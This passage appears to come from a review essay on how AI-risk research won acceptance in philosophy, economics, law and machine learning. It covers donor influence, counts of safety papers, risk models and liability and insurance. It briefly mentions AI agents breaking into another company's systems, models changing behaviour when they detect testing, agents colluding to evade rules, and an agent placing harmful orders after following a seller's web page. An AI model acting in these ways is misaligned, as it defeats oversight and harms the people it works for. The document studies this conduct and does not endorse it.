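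The cases are not a fully independent test of the theory either, because some of the people involved knew it. Muehlhauser was running MIRI when he interviewed Frickel and asked him who might apply such research. Frickel called the theory "something like a recipe" for organising experts to change their field. By August 2015 Muehlhauser was a research analyst at GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy grew. If people who build a field follow the recipe, their success shows that it can work, but not that movements usually succeed that way.

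Frickel also warned in the interview that researchers learn little from case studies about the wider conditions in which movements arise. He wanted studies comparing disciplines and countries, and he asked whether some fields tend not to produce movements. Economics may be one of them, but its response to AI risk alone is not enough to tell.

### Did donors steer the research?

Cremer and Kemp (2024), two scholars of existential risk, offer the most developed criticism of the field's dependence on a few donors. In *Democratising Risk*, they argue that a "techno-utopian approach" dominates the field. This approach combines transhumanism with the view that total well-being should be as large as possible and with strong longtermism, which holds that effects on the distant future can matter most in deciding what to do. On Bostrom's definition of existential risk, a billion years of fair and sustainable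 life without major new technology would count as an existential catastrophe, because humanity would have missed most of its potential.

Cremer and Kemp argue that few people hold this combination of views. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of moral theories that includes utilitarianism. Cremer and Kemp add that billionaires and millionaires disproportionately support the field and often hold advisory positions in it, and that its main centres are in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area. They worry that a small, wealthy group could recommend dangerous policies for everyone, though they do not claim that an unpopular moral view must be false. They propose using a wider range of methods, giving the public a say, and studying how extinction might happen separately from how bad it would be.

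When the first version of "Democratising Risk" appeared in 2021, Cremer wrote that some senior scholars had tried to prevent its publication, largely because they feared offending funders. Cremer did not know whether the fear was justified. Even an unfounded fear could have affected research, since scholars who expect to lose a grant may drop a criticism without a donor asking them to.

The 2015 grants provide better documented evidence of influence. Dario Amodei, then a scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy, joined the review panel and argued for 11 proposals to reach the second round. Ten did, and four of those won grants. Open Philanthropy's impression was that none of the ten would have advanced without Amodei, so a donor's adviser probably changed four of the 37 awards, or about 11%. But Amodei was also an AI researcher, and judging technical proposals is a reviewer's job. Open Philanthropy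 also published an account of the episode and a list of its staff's ties to applicants, which is more than public agencies usually disclose about how they choose grants.

Defenders also point to funding for critics. The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, answered Cremer by offering to help fund critical work on the movement's ideas. In 2023 Open Philanthropy ran an essay contest on AI risk with $225,000 in prizes. One of the two top prizes went to economists who argued that interest rates show no sign that markets expect transformative AI soon. Thorstad and some of the philosophy fellows also criticised arguments for alarm while donors supported their work.

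These examples are good evidence that donors did not simply pay for the conclusions they wanted. They are weaker evidence that donors did not influence which questions scholars chose, because a donor can fund work on a question that few people outside the movement would have asked and still accept any answer. People who reject the whole subject also seldom apply for its fellowships, so grantees' opinions will vary less than those of academics generally, even when the funder is fair.

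Some readers replied that democratic funding would have failed in this case. A panel representing the public, or the average philosophy department, would probably not have paid for research on superintelligence in 2005. Donors can fund neglected questions without anyone else's agreement. This is a reasonable defence of private money at the start of a field, but it is less convincing once funding exceeds $1 billion a year and governments are using the results, because the question is no longer neglected and mistakes affect far more people.

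Cremer and Kemp's criticism also applies unevenly to the four disciplines, and most strongly to the philosophy that grew up around Bostrom. The definition of harm that Arbel and colleagues adopted for law requires no view about posthuman civilisations, and Jones's main estimate of what to spend on safety gives no weight to future generations. Donors may have influenced who worked on AI risk in law and economics, but the arguments do not depend on the donors' moral philosophy.

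Having more donors would reduce the danger, and the field is gaining them. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*, Coefficient Giving directed more than $200 million across all its causes in 2025 from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. But the OpenAI Foundation, one of the new donors, owns a large stake in OpenAI, and employees of AI companies are likely to provide much of the other new money. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of advanced AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". Redwood Research, a non-profit funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient, helped investigate how OpenAI's agents came to break into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Such investigators may need to criticise the companies whose success pays for their work.

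## How uptake shaped the questions that get studied

Donors can influence which questions scholars ask, and so can a discipline's methods. To study the worry that machines will escape human control, machine learning researchers have to turn it into a benchmark score, economists into an equation, and legal scholars into a point of doctrine. Some parts of the worry fit these forms much better than others.

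### A wide definition of safety

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, set out to show how much peer-reviewed research on AI safety has nothing to do with extinction. They searched the indexes Web of Science and Scopus for papers that combined a term for AI or machine learning with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align" and a word for a stage in a system's life, such as "train" or "deploy". They finished searching on November 1, 2023, and followed citations from 11 influential works to find more papers, for a total of 2,783. They kept 383 after dropping those that were not mainly about AI, gave no clear safety motive or applied only to one narrow use.

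The review sorted its 383 papers into eight groups by kind of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, as when a classifier fails on corrupted images. The smallest, "undesirable behavior", contained proofs about agents that rewrite themselves or resist correction, along with the papers directly about existential risk. The most common method was to design and test an algorithm, and the second most common was to simulate learning agents. About 10% of the papers offered algorithms with mathematical proofs, often without experiments.

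Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue that a definition of AI safety centred on existential risk may exclude researchers who work on safety for other reasons. It could also mislead the public about what the field does and make people who doubt the extreme scenarios resist safety measures in general. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh would rather treat AI safety as a continuation of safety engineering in fields such as aviation, though they still want research on existential risk.

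The search partly produced this result, because "robust" is a common word in machine learning for methods that tolerate messy data, which made noise likely to rank high. The review shows that a great deal of reliability research exists, but whether to give it the same name as work on loss of control is a choice about words. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also did not measure whether talk of extinction has put any researchers off.

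### Questions that suit the method

Catastrophe is not prominent under a narrower definition of safety either. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025 by their titles and abstracts. They counted work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems as safety, but not work on ordinary robustness. By that definition, safety papers grew from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, and totaled 2,182 over the six years.

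Interpretability, alignment training and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) made up 72% of the papers. Only 28 papers, or 1.3%, were mainly about controlling untrustworthy models, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. Silva and Oduro conclude that the catastrophic risks used to justify the field in public are almost absent from its reviewed papers. Their conclusion is too strong, because they gave each paper only one main topic, and someone who studies a model's internals may well hope to detect deception. But even a generous count that adds work on overseeing very capable systems, the theory of agents, groups of AI systems and models deliberately trained to misbehave comes to 200 papers, or about 9%.

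The kinds of evidence were narrower still.

| Evidence used | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Automated metrics are cheap, quick and easy to repeat, which suits conference review. They can measure how often a model gives a harmful answer, but not whether a tired employee would notice that the model was lying. Safety and ethics research also use different methods. In a later comparison of the two fields, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found most techniques for tracing models' inner mechanisms only in safety papers, while AI's effects on working conditions and the environment appeared much more often in ethics papers.

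Some questions fall between safety and ethics. Several papers in Silva and Oduro's collection found that filters for toxic language, or alignment training, disadvantage speakers of African American English. Safety measures cause this harm, yet researchers framed and published the papers as ethics. Silva and Oduro's definitions assign most work on bias to ethics, which accounts for part of the division they counted. Safety papers could still mention race under those definitions, but only 8 of the 2,182 did. *Brainrot* (2026), a review of which AI harms get studied, found that only 10 of 18,000 articles at leading AI venues in 2025 dealt with harms to thinking and mental health, such as addiction or the loss of skills. To measure whether people lose a skill, a researcher may have to follow them for months.

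These figures cover only accepted papers. They are consistent with reviewers selecting by method, but they would look the same if hardly anyone had submitted studies of people. A proper test would compare accepted papers with rejected ones.

In economics, *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?*, an online guide for researchers, suggests that existential catastrophe may be hard to publish on because economists like to study trade-offs. They call extinction a corner solution, an extreme that leaves nothing to trade off. The guide also points to a more promising question, from a list by the UK's AI Security Institute. In 2015 the economist Gabriel Carroll studied an employer who does not know everything a worker might do, and showed that the contract with the best guaranteed result pays the worker a fixed share of the output. His proof assumes that nothing the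 worker can do would severely harm the employer, which is reasonable for a salesperson but not for an advanced AI system. An economist can therefore start from a respected theorem and ask what the best contract would be without that assumption.

Lawyers can likewise approach AI risk through existing doctrine. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) analyzes existential risk from AI using the precautionary principle, which allows authorities to act against a serious danger before the evidence is conclusive. The 2024 agenda for law professors also started from established fields such as antitrust.

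### Checking the supposed gaps

Until recently, there seemed to be a clear gap in research on interactions among many AI systems. Agents that are each safe alone may collude to get round a rule, or one agent may make an error that others pass on and enlarge. Silva and Oduro found only 19 papers mainly about such problems in six years. But *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) treats them as a separate category, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites two tests from May 2026 of how agents share information. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls empirical work on collusion and correlated failures limited. Still, researchers are no longer ignoring the topic, and some of the new work takes the form of benchmarks, which conference reviewers know how to assess.

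There are many estimates of the probability of catastrophe but few models that explain them. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts over three rounds, letting them see one another's reasons. The experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of risk at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments took no new measures. A loss of more than $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, so these figures cannot be compared with survey answers about extinction.

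*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, describes only a small number of publications on how to estimate the probability of AI risks. Most work on catastrophic risk still describes scenarios without attaching probabilities. One newer method divides an attack into steps and estimates each step's probability from past incidents, test results and expert judgement. Most current models also treat their uncertain quantities as independent, which can badly distort the result. Suppose an attack has three steps, each with a 20% chance of success. If the steps are independent, the attack succeeds 0.8% of the time. If a single skill decides all three, it succeeds 20% of the time, or 25 times as often. Checking for dependence between quantities gets harder as models grow, because even ten quantities form 45 pairs.

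The more developed risk models concern cyberattacks, which leave records, while loss of control has no comparable history. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends Bayesian methods, which start from expert judgement and revise it as evidence arrives. These methods would not fully satisfy the referees who called Growiec and Prettner's probabilities subjective, because the starting probability would still be subjective, but they would show what evidence could change it.

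It is harder to tell whether researchers have neglected the conduct of AI companies. A meeting in Singapore in May 2026, with more than 100 participants from 13 countries, produced *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). It reports that audits of how AI organisations manage safety are uncommon, and calls for research on why companies fail to apply safeguards that already exist. Only 13 of Silva and Oduro's safety papers were mainly about auditing and outside evaluation. But sociologists, management scholars and lawyers who study companies seldom publish at machine learning conferences, so a low count there does not establish neglect.

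The same caution applies to international enforcement. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) deals with liability across borders, and the Singapore list includes hardware that would let companies or states prove they are keeping a promise without revealing secrets. The difficulty may lie more in combining the legal and technical work, because a failed hardware check has consequences only if a treaty provides for them, and a treaty is hard to enforce if nobody can detect violations.

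### Liability for a catastrophe

Liability shows how much each discipline depends on the others. Tort law is America's current default for governing advanced AI, according to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and it varies from state to state. Legal scholars can propose who should pay, how careful a company must be, and whether a regulator may demand money in advance, but they need economists to work out how companies would respond.

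*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two companies racing to deploy artificial general intelligence. If the system proves unsafe, both suffer the same loss, whichever of them deployed it. That loss therefore drops out when a company compares going first with going second, and it gives neither a reason to wait. A fine that falls due only after extinction is useless, so the model instead makes the leading company put up money before deployment, which it forfeits if the system is unsafe. The company then deploys only once the system's value reaches

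V = (I + (1 − π)F) / (π(1 − 2S)).

Here I is the cost of deployment, π is the chance that the system is safe, F is the money at stake, and S is the share of the value that goes to the rival. Suppose deployment costs $10 billion, the rival would get 30% of the value, and the system has a 90% chance of being safe. Without a deposit, the company deploys once the system is worth about $28 billion. A $100 billion deposit doubles that threshold to about $56 billion. If the chance of safety is 99%, the same deposit raises the threshold only from about $25 billion to $28 billion.

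The regulator therefore has to get a good estimate of π from computer scientists, who cannot yet supply one. Casper and colleagues report that some models now recognise when someone is testing them and change their behaviour, so a good test result may be weak evidence of how a model will behave after release.

Computer scientists would also have to make harm traceable to its causes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an AI agent that places forty harmful orders before anyone looks. A seller's web page, the software that retrieved it, the model that followed it, the agent's authority to place orders and the slow review all contributed. A court cannot divide the blame without a record of what the agent decided and did at each step. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) also identifies a need for good ways to measure whether human oversight works and standard ways to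 document new risks during development. Both would help a court decide whether a developer had been careful enough.

Insurance could cover damages that a company cannot afford, but an insured company has less reason to be careful. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, collects cases in which insurers overcame this problem by inspecting customers, setting safety conditions and charging riskier firms more. In other cases, insurers underpriced the risk to win business or encouraged box-ticking. Trout proposes requiring insurance for catastrophic risks only, and designing the requirement to encourage a single specialised insurer, ideally owned by the developers it covers. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the article. The insurer, too, would need an estimate of the probability of a claim. A policy that pays $10 billion has to cost at least $10 million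 a year if the yearly chance of a claim is 1 in 1,000, and at least $100 million if it is 1 in 100.

A law review could publish the rule, an economics journal the model and a computer science conference the record-keeping software without anyone checking that the three work together. Roytburg and Miller found that even safety and ethics researchers who attend the same kinds of conference rarely write papers together.

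### Expert priorities and published papers

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked researchers to rate 105 technical areas from 1 to 5, both on whether solving the area's problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm and on whether $10 million over two years would bring real progress. Each area's score, out of 25, is the product of its two average ratings. The table sets some of the 15 highest-ranked areas beside the closest categories in Silva and Oduro's count, though the match is only rough.

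| Area | Score | Raters | Papers, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 20.2 | 3 | 12 |
| Tests for deception and scheming | 20.2 | 4 | 14 |
| Measuring groups of AI systems | 18.4 | 7 | 19 |
| Validating and applying interpretability | 17.5 | 7 or 8 | 761 |
| Control of untrusted models | 17.0 | 4 | 2 |

The experts rated all of these areas as promising, but only interpretability has a large reviewed literature. Some of the missing work exists elsewhere. O'Brien and colleagues point out that AI companies, government institutes and a few independent groups test models for dangerous capabilities and often publish the results in their own reports. The survey also closed in March 2025, so most research it might have encouraged would not yet appear in these counts.

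The ranking is fragile. Of the 515 researchers invited, 53 took part, and most areas had only a handful of raters. The top-ranked area, forecasting which abilities appear as models grow, scored 21.25, partly because all three people who rated its importance gave it a 5. If a fourth person had given it a 1, its score would have fallen to 17 and it would have tied for fourteenth place.

Priority lists also reflect the limits of the people who draw them up. O'Brien and colleagues left out governance, and 84% of their respondents who gave their field worked in machine learning or computer science. Casper and colleagues also excluded policy research, yet they write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents and that better methods are not enough without stronger incentives and accountability, which are subjects that economists and lawyers study. The early count by Juric and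 colleagues had already found little policy research.

Saeri and colleagues' panel rated social as well as technical risks, and gave different answers. Competition between developers, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks tied for the highest severity rating, with the concentration of power just behind. These ratings suggest that a list confined to technical research leaves out much of what experts fear. They do not show that another paper on competition would do more good than another on interpretability, because the panel was rating dangers, not research topics.

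### The price of joining and of staying out

Acceptance can broaden a topic until the original question is a small part of it. By the generous count above, only about one in ten safety papers at the main conferences are about the problems closest to catastrophe. In economics, how much to invest in safety was only one of the sixteen subjects in the 2025 NBER volume.

A small share of a large field can still amount to many papers. The 200 papers in the generous count average 33 a year, almost as many as all the safety papers Silva and Oduro found for 2020. Broadening the term "AI safety" does more damage when money or posts are limited, because a department that wants someone in the area can hire a specialist in chatbot training and consider the subject covered.

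Academic work is also slower than a forum post, which can describe the field as it is that week. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh finished the search for their review in November 2023, and the review came out in 2025. By then, the conferences in Silva and Oduro's sample were publishing eight times as many safety papers a year as in 2023 (1,282 against 160), many of them about language models.

People who publish outside academic journals can publish faster, but they may hear mainly from readers who share their assumptions. Critics found the errors in the *AI 2027* model only after it had reached a wide audience. Submitting to a journal does not guarantee expert criticism either, because editors can reject a paper without sending it to reviewers, as happened to Growiec.

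### Criticism without a journal

One possible compromise is to pay experts to criticise work that is already public. The Unjournal does this for economics and other quantitative social science, and publishes the evaluations so that others can cite them. In 2025 it explored a similar service for law, where expert review is rare. It has paused that project until it has more capacity and a senior legal scholar to champion it, according to its *Legal Scholarship Candidates* (2026). In the meantime it has built a trial tool that uses AI to rank legal papers, including papers on liability for AI, by how useful an evaluation would be. Nobody has yet checked those rankings against human choices.

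The pause suggests money is not the only obstacle. Frickel and Gross expected new intellectual movements to need support from high-status members of a field, and a new way of reviewing research seems to need it too.

New journals such as *Philosophy of AI* and the planned alignment journal offer a more familiar kind of approval, but it is too early to know whether hiring committees will give either much weight. Both serve people who already care about the subject, so they may not attract a sceptical economist or an expert on insurance law.

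Joint appointments might do more for problems such as liability, because the person hired has to satisfy colleagues in two fields. Kasirzadeh belongs to the philosophy department and a software department at Carnegie Mellon University, and wrote *AI Safety for Everyone* with Gyevnar, who was in Edinburgh's informatics school. We can't tell from one case whether the post made the collaboration possible, since someone already interested in both subjects is the most likely to seek such a job.
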